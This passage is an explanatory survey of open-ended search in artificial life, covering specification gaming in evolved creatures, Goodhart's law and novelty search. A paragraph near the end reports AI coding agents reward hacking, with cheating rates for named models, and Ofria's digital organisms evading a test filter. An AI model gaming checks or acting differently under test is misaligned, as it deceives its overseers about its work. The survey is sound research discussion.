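These results also weaken the early hope that models might learn repair without being trained for it. In the comparison by Zuo and colleagues, models trained only for persistence repaired almost nothing on average, although Mordvintsev and colleagues had observed that such models often regrew some of what they had lost. Models trained only for growth made the damage worse. Training for repair can also have side effects. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that when the system couldn't make an animal's eyes stable enough, it grew spare ones,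 so the animal might have three.

A model that passes all three tests may still do things that the tests don't cover. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three models to grow, maintain and repair a green gecko. The picture looked still, but all three models kept making tiny oscillations instead of settling into a fixed state. The gecko always came back after large damage, but in the two models whose recoveries they illustrate, the underlying state sometimes settled into a different oscillation. The training error depends only on the visible numbers, so the hidden ones can end up in many different states while the picture stays the same. This probably doesn't matter for a picture, but someone who wanted the organism to return to its original state would need a stricter test.

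### Where exact targets work

An exact target works best when a short check can show whether it has been met and a near miss scores better than a complete failure. These examples rarely meet both conditions. On a square grid, a few steps are enough to prove that a pattern is a spaceship, but a pattern that almost recurs gets no partial credit. The picture error gives the search gradual feedback but covers only the moments when the program measures it. The majority score also rewards partial success, but it is calculated from a sample of the roughly 7 × 10^44 possible starting states on a 149-cell ring, and the choice of sample determined whether block expansion looked successful.

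Searches for exact targets have still led to surprises, when people examined the results and recognised behaviour that the target did not specify. The program gfind found a spaceship in Diamoeba, a variant of the Game of Life. David Bell showed that two copies placed back to back fill the plane with live cells, which answered an open question that carried a 50-dollar prize. Crutchfield and colleagues discovered the particle strategies by studying pictures of how the evolved rules behaved. They could not have learned from a score of 0.775 that there were any particles.

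A search with an exact target gives no credit for anything outside its definition. If a rule had filled the ring with patterns that copied themselves, it would have scored zero on the majority test. A broader definition can still exclude interesting behaviour. The spaceship condition covers moving patterns of every shape, but it excludes a puffer, which leaves debris behind as it moves, and the highway of Langton's ant, whose trail keeps getting longer. It would also exclude most of Lenia's gliding creatures, because their cells seldom return to exactly the same values. A text prompt allows looser wording, but someone still has to specify what to look for.

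## Specified objectives met by unintended behaviour

Unlike spaceships, most behaviours that artificial-life researchers want have no exact definition. To find creatures that walk or jump, researchers have to choose a measure that walking or jumping usually increases, such as distance covered or height reached, and search for creatures that score well on it. The search may produce creatures that score just as well by doing something else. This happened on the majority task, where block-expanding rules scored well during evolution without the coordination that Crutchfield and colleagues were looking for.

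### What counts as gaming

A result games a criterion if it scores well but lacks the behaviour the designer wanted the criterion to pick out. The score shows only that the result did well, so someone has to find out in another way, usually by watching, that the behaviour is missing. Gaming requires no intention, so even a creature made of a few blocks and joints can do it. Criteria other than formulas for speed or height can also be gamed. A neural automaton can match a picture only at the moments when the program compares them, random noise can score as novel, and meaningless images can get high scores from a model that judges pictures.

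Gaming differs from three other outcomes that frustrate or surprise researchers:

- **Failed search.** Nothing scores well. When a million random rules produced no glider gun, the test for guns was sound, but random sampling was too weak to pass it.
- **A simulator fault.** The program that runs the world contains an error, which may or may not affect the score. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. A change to the simulator had left the arm's main motor dead, and evolution took five times as long as before. The successful arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that the whole robot swung round. The simulator was faulty, but the arm really did reach the target.
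- **A welcome surprise.** The wanted behaviour appears, but by a method nobody expected. Another group evolved fast gaits for a six-legged robot, one for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet in the air, but one simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Whether a surprise is welcome depends on what the researchers wanted to know. One team evolved ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table, then locked the gripper shut, expecting that the arm could now only push the box. The search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers open, so that they held the box firmly. This result defeats an experiment on what an arm can do without grasping, but it is a success for anyone who only wants to move the box.

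Suspected gaming can also turn out to be genuine success. Babak Hodjat used evolution to produce programs that forward the correct one of several input signals, and one of them seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected a bug in the scoring, so they ran the program on every possible case, and it got them all right. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Testing every case can show whether a success is genuine, but few criteria in artificial life allow such a test.

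### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, a name from economics. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people use it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

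Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem as one of selection. Let G(s) be how good a state s really is, and M(s) the number that the designer can measure. The designer keeps every state for which M(s) is at least some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation of this kind breaks the statistical link between M and G. They distinguish four forms:

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. Suppose the goal and the error are independent, both average zero, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A state that scores 4 then has a true value of 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
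- **Extremal.** Very high scores occur only under unusual conditions, where the measure and the goal are related differently. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure, or on something connected with it, breaks the link. If a teacher changes pupils' grades, the grades go up but nobody learns more.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

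Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids regressional error. It is the mildest form, because in their simple model a higher score still means a better result on average. The gaming found in evolved creatures is mostly closer to the extremal form. A designer who rewards speed imagines bodies of ordinary proportions that move fast by using their limbs, but the search finds bodies whose speed comes from something else. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

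El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how often that discrepancy is extremely large. If the tail is long enough, the highest scores come mainly from error. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. A simulator with a bug can produce such errors, since it may be accurate in almost every state and wildly wrong in a few.

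### The anecdote collection

Researchers who evolve digital creatures have long told each other stories about gaming, usually as comic relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for such stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90, and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. The stories are first-hand accounts, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and the collection sorts them into four categories:

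- fitness functions that did not express what the experimenter wanted;
- unintended debugging, in which evolution exploited unknown faults in software or hardware;
- legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations;
- results that resembled something in biology.

Most of the gaming is in the first two categories. The elbow-walking robot belongs to the third.

The collection cannot show how often gaming happens. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred, and striking cases were favoured because contributors chose which stories to send and the organisers then picked the best. Gaming is also underreported, because papers usually describe only the final, successful experiment, and researchers who never noticed that a result was gaming the score had no story to send. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and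 what they did select is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. They base this on experience, and suggest a survey to find out how common surprise is. The anecdotes are much better evidence of how gaming happens, since many of them explain how it worked and how researchers tried to fix it.

### Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jumped as high as possible. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and the search could change both the body and the way it moved. The original score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

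score = max over t of h(t)

Here h(t) is the height of the centre of gravity at time t. This formula produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. A uniform post one metre tall, for example, scores higher without moving because its centre of gravity is already 50 centimetres up, while even the top of a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres reaches only about 22 centimetres, and its centre of gravity is lower still.

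Krcah then changed the score to exclude towers. The program noted which block was closest to the ground at the start and measured the greatest height that this block reached:

score = max over t of b(t)

Here b(t) is the height of that block. A motionless tower now scores almost nothing, because its bottom block stays where it is. The new experiments produced some extremely tall creatures whose scores were nearly ten times better, which, judged by score alone, looked like a breakthrough in jumping.

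Krcah watched the creatures and saw that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first. The body turned over as it fell, which swung the foot high into the air. The program was tracking the foot block, so a longer pole gave a higher score.

Both formulas tracked a single point on the body, and a tall enough body can have one point high up without jumping. In a real jump, the whole body leaves the ground. A closer formula would measure the height of the body's lowest point at each moment and take the maximum. A tower would score zero, and a somersaulting pole would score only for the brief moments when no part of it touched the ground. Even this formula could be exploited by a creature with a heavy head and a long, light leg, which might pull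 its leg up quickly and stay off the ground until its head fell. The published account ends with the somersaults, so it doesn't show whether another repair would have worked.

### Scores that are too broad

Krcah's work built on experiments that Karl Sims published in 1994, in which creatures made of blocks evolved to walk, swim and jump. Sims hoped that the land creatures would push themselves along with limbs or snake-like motions. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Speed from falling counted as much as speed from the creature's own movements, so the search produced tall, rigid creatures that toppled over, some adding a somersault to travel further.

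Taller creatures scored better because they could move farther by falling over. If a post ten metres tall tips over about its base, its centre moves roughly five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds without any limbs or control. A post twice as tall averages twice that speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall and settle before the program began to reward its movement.

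A score can also reward unwanted solutions because experts leave out conditions that seem too obvious to state. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another case, researchers used a program called GenProg to repair faulty sorting software and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the software so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The empty list would have failed a test that also checked for the original numbers.

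### Errors in the simulated physics

Sims's swimming creatures exploited a fault in the simulator itself. The wish was for creatures that swam well, and speed through the water seemed a reasonable measure of that. But the simulator calculated motion by the Euler method, which advances time in steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t) · Δt

v(t + Δt) = v(t) + a(t) · Δt

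Here x is position, v is speed, a is acceleration and Δt is the length of a step. The errors are small for slow movements but accumulate for fast ones. For example, a weight on a spring keeps the same energy if there is no friction, but under the Euler method each step multiplies that energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 11 percent over a thousand steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows about 21,000-fold.

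Sims's creatures gained free energy from similar errors by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, and they shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures that Sims was evolving to jump exploited a different fault, in the collision code, which threw them into the air when two corners of the body touched in a certain way. Sims had to correct the physics, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that did not depend on these faults. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming quotes Sims's warning that any bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

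Later researchers met the same problem in soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search shrank the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the robots vibrated across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

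William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new stable structure of carbon atoms, something like a buckyball, which is a hollow cage. A stable structure has low energy, so the search minimised the energy calculated by the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. It found a structure with very low energy in which all the atoms occupied the same point in space. This is physically impossible, but the model did not exclude it. The physicists patched the model, and the next search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

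This is a clear case of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A model of atomic forces can be reliable for the arrangements physicists normally study and still give absurd answers for others. Because the search minimised energy, it went straight to the arrangements with absurd answers, which had the lowest energies.

### Accidental patterns in the test

Even a sensible score and a correct simulator can mislead if the test situations share a feature the designer overlooked. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, for example, wanted to evolve neural networks that learned which foods were safe during their lifetimes. They showed each network a series of objects, rewarded it for eating edible ones and punished it for eating poisonous ones. Which objects were poisonous changed at random from one generation to the next, so evolution could not build the answer into the network.

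Some of the best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their information about the objects. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly every time by eating if the last object was poison and refusing if it was food, without learning which objects were safe. The researchers fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order. If food and poison are equally likely at each turn, that strategy is right only half the time.

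### Organisms that behave differently under test

Charles Ofria experimented with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. An organism could run its code faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Improvements in replication speed could interfere with this, so he aimed to prevent them altogether.

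Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the normal environment. Some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs, so they appeared slow, passed the test, and went on to replicate quickly in the main population. They did not need to know that they were being tested. Natural selection favoured mutations that happened to halt replication on those inputs, because they protected their carriers from deletion.

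Ofria changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

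This case comes closest to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The organisms had no aims, but natural selection favoured fast replication while Ofria's filter opposed it, so any trait that defeated the filter spread.

A result can also interfere with the scoring itself. In another GenProg experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. The scoring code then had nothing to compare and gave every program in the population a perfect score, but the researchers inspected the programs and found that they were still broken. GenProg eventually produced real repairs after the researchers updated the scoring or forbade certain actions.

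### Stronger search and better repairs

These cases suggest an argument that gaming becomes more likely as search methods improve:

1. A higher score usually goes with more of the wanted behaviour, but a few possible results score well without it.
2. Some of those few score higher than any result that shows the behaviour.
3. A stronger search gets closer to the highest possible score.
4. A stronger search is therefore more likely to return a result that lacks the behaviour.

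Manheim and Garrabrant likewise hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy. For example, suppose one creature in 100,000 triggers a fault that gives it an unbeatable score. A search that tries 1,000 random creatures has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a creature, while one that tries a million is almost certain to. An evolutionary search may find one much sooner if each step towards the exploit raises the score, as each increase in height did for Sims's falling creatures.

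An evolutionary program that played the video game Q\*bert for points found a sequence of moves that stopped the game from advancing to the next level but kept it awarding points. This raised the best score by an AI player from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, and even its original developers did not know of the bug.

The argument depends heavily on its second step, which is sometimes false. On the majority task, rules that used particles scored higher than rules that expanded blocks, but evolution seldom found the particle rules. A stronger search would probably have found them more often and so produced less gaming. In GenProg's sorting task, a correct program and one that returns an empty list both get full marks, so the result depends on which is easier to find. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what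 the designer wanted. A weak search can therefore produce gaming too, and a stronger search makes it worse mainly when the exploit scores higher than every intended solution.

Another, more practical reply is that an exploit exposes a fault that somebody can repair. Robert Feldt, for instance, tried to evolve a control system for braking aircraft on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect results. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the numbers overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs, and that work helped start a new branch of software engineering.

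Repairs also worked for Sims's creatures, the soft robots, the food-learning networks and, at the second attempt, Ofria's organisms. However, Krcah's revised score opened a new loophole, and the physicists gave up on the carbon model. These cases can't show how often repairs succeed, for the same reason that the anecdotes can't show how common gaming is. The successes do show that a designer who keeps looking at the results can often close one loophole after another. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look for exploits as an adversary would.

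But researchers can repair a score only if they recognise that a result is wrong. That was easy for Krcah, because anyone can see that a falling pole is not jumping. It is harder in a search for unknown forms of life, where a strange pattern with a high score might be exploiting a loophole or might be the discovery the researcher hoped for. Changing the score to exclude everything that looks wrong may limit the search to what people already expected.

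AI agents that carry out tasks on computers also game their objectives. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a system that improves a coding agent by repeatedly modifying its code and testing the result, reported some objective hacking, in which the score improved but the underlying problem remained. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unlike the anecdotes,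 these figures come from a known number of scenarios, but they are considerably uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The test also counts agents that cross a boundary they should have respected, which is broader than gaming in the strict sense.

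## Rewarding novelty instead of a goal

A score can mislead a search even if only the right behaviour can earn the highest score. Scores may have to fall before they rise on the way to that behaviour, and a search that always breeds from the highest scorers will then evolve towards something else. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this deception. One response is to reward novelty instead of progress towards a goal.

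### Deception

A search might score robots in a maze by how close they finish to the goal. One corridor is a dead end that stops 10 units from the goal, with a wall in between. The only open route first leads the robot 60 units away. A robot that drives into the dead end outscores one that has covered the first part of the open route, so the search breeds from the first robot and discards the second. Small changes to the first robot's controller mostly produce robots that finish in the same dead end or do worse.

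Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stones" for intermediate results that lead to a goal.

A problem counts as deceptive here if a reasonable evolutionary search will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This broad definition also covers problems whose scores give no direction at all, such as searching for glider guns with a yes-or-no test that nearly every rule fails. Training on a series of easier tasks can help, but whoever designs the series has to know which intermediate steps lead to the goal. Keeping the population varied can help too, but the search still favours whatever scores highest.

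### The argument for dropping the goal

Lehman and Stanley had introduced their alternative, novelty search, three years earlier in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A search can reach an ambitious goal only by way of stepping stones.
2. A score for closeness to the goal often ranks those stepping stones low, and this gets worse as goals become more ambitious.
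3. People can seldom identify the stepping stones in advance, so they can't write a score that rewards them.
4. A better search method does not help if it relies on the same misleading score.
5. A search that rewards every new behaviour will also reward the stepping stones, although it can't tell which they are.
6. In many tasks the number of clearly different behaviours is limited, so such a search does not wander for ever.
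7. A search for novelty can therefore reach some goals that a direct search would miss.

The claim about ambitious goals began as an intuition. A related chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, supports it with experiments on increasingly difficult problems. A two-legged robot illustrates the claim that behaviours are limited. Early controllers make it fall over. Many different networks make it fall at the same spot, and they all count as one behaviour if the program records only where the robot ends up. Once the search has recorded a few ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for longer to do anything new.

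Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to infer that novelty search is simply better. Yet their paper ends with a bolder idea, that people must be willing to abandon their highest goals to achieve them. This doesn't follow, because their argument doesn't show how often scores are deceptive. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley give further reasons to doubt fixed goals, based on Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures.

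### How novelty search works

The researcher first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that a program records from each run, such as the coordinates of the place where a robot stops. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run every candidate in the population and record its behaviour.
2. For each candidate, find the k most similar behaviours in the rest of the population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
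3. Score the candidate by its average distance from them.
4. Add its behaviour to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next population from the highest scorers.

The novelty score is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [ dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ) ]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of x, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on, and dist measures how far apart two behaviours are.

Suppose that k is 2, the archive contains the points (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the population has no other members. An outcome at (0, 0) is at distances 0, 5 and 10 from these points, so its score, the average of the two smallest distances, is 2.5. An outcome at (6, 0) is 5 from (3, 4), 6 from (0, 0) and 8 from (6, 8), so it scores 5.5 and the search ranks it higher. Once (6, 0) is in the archive, a second outcome at the same place scores only 2.5, because its nearest neighbour is now at distance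 0.

Nothing in the formula depends on the goal. If there is one, the program has to check separately whether a candidate has reached it.

### The maze and biped experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two mazes with misleading dead ends. A neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. They evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In each run, they chose parents in one of three ways: by how close the robot finished to the goal, by how novel its finishing position was, or at random. They did 40 runs of each kind on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run, and counted a run as successful if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

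| Parents chosen by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 robots to find a solution, while goal-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing parents at random.

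These mazes suit novelty search because the goal is a place and the behaviour description records places, so a search that spreads its robots over the whole maze will eventually put one at the goal. The researchers also tried describing behaviour by the robot's distance from the goal. Robots in different corridors then counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, and the success rate on the hard maze fell to 11 of 40.

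The other, harder experiment gave a simulated two-legged robot 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. The program based the novelty score on the robot's position, recorded once a second. Across 50 runs of each method, the robot walked an average of 4.04 metres with controllers from novelty search and 2.88 metres with those from the goal-based search. The longest distances were 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for the goal-based search. Novelty search found rhythmic gaits in 80 percent of its runs, while more than 40 percent of the goal-based runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps.

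Distance still influenced the novelty score, since a robot that walked farther than any before it ended up somewhere new. Rewarding many kinds of movement worked better than rewarding distance alone in this experiment, but the positions the program compared were closely related to the goal.

### Novelty is a moving objective

Novelty search still has an objective in the ordinary sense, because it is designed to raise a score. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes its aim as maximising the novelty score. Lehman and Stanley did, however, give up a fixed goal. A behaviour that scores well early in a search may score badly later, when the archive contains others like it.

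Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, tested whether it matters that the set of behaviours used for comparison keeps changing. They ran novelty search on the hard maze and on a robot arm that pushes a ball, then replaced the population with random individuals. They let the comparison set keep changing in some runs and froze it in others. They regularly produced thousands of mutated offspring from each individual and measured how much of the behaviour space these offspring covered. Coverage dropped after the replacement in both cases, but it recovered only when the comparison set kept changing.

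When selection rewards novelty, an individual survives if it behaves in a way that few others recently have, which usually means behaving very differently from its parent. Selection therefore favours individuals whose offspring differ a lot from them. Doncieux and colleagues see this as an advantage because such lineages can adapt quickly, but they add that it can fail where good solutions are fragile, as in two-legged walking, where most large changes make the robot fall.

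A system can also game a reward for novelty by producing results that are new in ways nobody cares about. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes removing rewards altogether, leaving computing units to survive or dissolve according to the energy they use. The paper cites novelty search in support and claims that this design would make gaming human intent "structurally impossible". Ofria's digital organisms give reason to doubt that claim, because natural selection favoured those that got round the filter. Someone also has to write the energy rule, and units might survive under it without developing the intelligence Zare hopes for.

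### What counts as different

A poor behaviour description can make novelty worthless. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot described only by the direction it faces at the end. Under that description, the robot can produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) measured how irrelevant features in the behaviour description affect novelty search. In their artificial task, each candidate consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, and only the first point had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The search needed 63,440 evaluations on average when the behaviour description contained only that point, but when it contained all four, 29 of 70 runs had found no solution after two million.

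They then made the description coarser by folding the grid in half, so that each position was treated as identical to its mirror image. Folding it along the diagonal from start to goal paired equally promising positions, and the number of evaluations needed fell to 27,427. Folding it along the other diagonal paired the start with the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. The two folded spaces were the same size, so the difference came entirely from how well each one fitted the task.

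Kistemaker and Whiteson find it ironic that a method meant to work independently of the goal relies on knowledge so closely connected with that goal. They partly defend the method by pointing out that the designer has to know which features matter but not how they affect success. In the maze, for instance, the designer can guess that position matters without knowing the route.

Describing a robot's behaviour in more detail does not always make novelty search worse. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run (400 numbers), novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They suggested that NEAT helped by trying simple controllers first. Kistemaker and Whiteson noticed that a robot's successive positions in that maze were strongly correlated, so the extra numbers added little information. In the medium maze, where the correlation was weaker, they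 found that recording only the final position worked better than recording eight positions. But eight worked better in a star-shaped maze with a similarly weak correlation, and they could not fully explain why. Researchers have since developed ways for a program to learn the description, though it still needs data to learn from.

### Very large spaces and minimal criteria

Novelty search relies on the task to limit the possible outcomes. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-based search in 2, which is not a significant difference. In the earlier example with three archive points, an outcome at (60, 0) would score about 55.9, ten times as much as one at (6, 0), although a robot needs no skill to keep driving in a straight line.

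Even in a limited behaviour space, novelty search does not favour useful behaviours. *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2019) argues that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random search, in that it tends to sample the behaviour space evenly. With even sampling, if the wanted behaviours fill a thousandth of that space, only about one run in a thousand will produce them. This could still be much better than choosing parameters at random. Most random Lenia worlds die out or fill the grid, and a search that sampled different outcomes evenly would produce few of either.

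To keep the search out of worthless regions, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria, conditions that an outcome must meet before its novelty counts:

score(x) = ρ(x) if x meets the criterion, and 0 if it does not

Lehman and Stanley drew the idea of minimal criteria from nature, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. In the open maze, one such criterion could require the robot to finish inside the original boundary. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that a follow-up study by Lehman and Stanley showed that minimal criteria can speed up novelty search.

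A minimal criterion is easier to write than a full objective because it only has to exclude clearly worthless candidates. For Lenia, it might require the grid to be neither empty nor full at the end of the rollout. The criterion is still a guess, though, and can be too loose or too strict. A slowly dying world would pass if the rollout ended early enough, while a stricter rule could exclude stepping stones to more interesting worlds. If nothing in the first population meets the criterion, every candidate scores zero and the search has no direction until one passes by chance.

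Another remedy is to combine novelty with a score for the goal, for example as a weighted sum, though this is not possible in a search for unknown creatures, which has no such goal. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) describes several such methods for refocusing a search that would otherwise spend most of its effort in unpromising regions. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with the goal produced more exact ones.

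### Noise that counts as novelty

Random noise is a problem for novelty search because every sample is different. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that is rewarded for unfamiliar sights and so keeps watching a screen of static. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, list it as a weakness of optimising for novelty alone.

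The effect is very large if a program compares raw grids. Suppose a grid has 10,000 cells, each live or dead, and the distance between two outcomes is the number of cells that differ. Two grids that each contain only a glider differ in at most 10 cells, but two grids of random static differ in about 5,000. Adding static to the archive doesn't make new static score as less novel, because the next sample will still differ from every stored one in about 5,000 cells.

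A coarser behaviour description stops the search from repeatedly rewarding static. If the program records only the fraction of live cells, all static scores close to one half. New static soon earns no reward because the archive already contains similar scores. However, any creature that covers half the grid will then count as the same behaviour as static.

Lehman and Stanley expected chaotic behaviour to appear late in their experiments, since it usually takes a large network and NEAT tries small ones first. In cellular automata, trying simple rules first would not delay chaotic behaviour in the same way, because the rule behind the random "slime" that Bedau describes is as short as Conway's.

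One reply is to require outcomes to be learnable as well as new. Momennejad and Raileanu also point to a recent measure called epiplexity, which estimates how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Random static should score low because it contains almost nothing to learn.

### PBT-NCA

In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) used novelty to select whole worlds. Their substrate is Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata, in which several neural networks compete for territory on one grid. When networks reach the same cell, each proposes a change to it, and the cell takes on a mixture of the proposals, weighted by how strongly each network attacks and defends there. While the world runs, training keeps adjusting each network's weights to enlarge its territory. Such worlds often freeze, turn into noise or end up with one network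 holding the whole grid.

The search method, PBT-NCA, runs 30 worlds through 500 rounds, called meta-iterations. In each round, every world runs for 12 steps and gets a score. Every fifth round, the program replaces the lowest-scoring quarter of the worlds with copies of worlds from the top quarter. Each copy continues from its parent's current state, but with noise added to the network weights and occasional changes of 20 percent to settings such as the learning rate.

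The score is the sum of two parts, F = N + D:

- **N, archive novelty.** The program summarises each run in a few statistics, including each network's average share of the living matter, how much that share varies, and how mixed the territory is. N is the mean distance from these statistics to the eight nearest sets in the archive. The archive has a limited size and drops its oldest entries first.
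- **D, visual diversity.** DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without labels, turns each frame into an embedding. The program measures how much this differs from the embeddings of the other 29 worlds at the same moment, takes the median, and averages the medians over the run. D therefore compares a world with its contemporaries rather than with its own past.

The researchers report rotating spirals, amoeba-like bodies that change shape as they move, gliders, and clusters that eject groups of cells to colonise distant areas. The score does not reward any of these in particular.

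The paper compares PBT-NCA with two baselines: the original substrate with its default settings, and a population of 30 worlds with randomly drawn settings, each run for the same total of 6,000 steps. The default settings produced noise, and the random ones produced some regular cycles. But the paper shows only three sample frames for each baseline and gives no scores for either. Anyone choosing frames from 30 worlds and 500 rounds could probably find some striking ones, so this comparison can't show how much the novelty score contributed.

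The paper's main numerical evidence is a measure called effective complexity:

C = H · (1 − L)

H is the variety of the grid, scaled to run from 0 to 1. L is the compressed size of the grid's data as a fraction of its original size. A uniform grid has an H of 0, and pure noise, which no program can compress, has an L of 1, so both score zero. Worlds with seven networks scored about 0.21 on average, give or take 0.05. Berdica and colleagues conclude that these worlds stay at the "edge of chaos", between frozen order and randomness.

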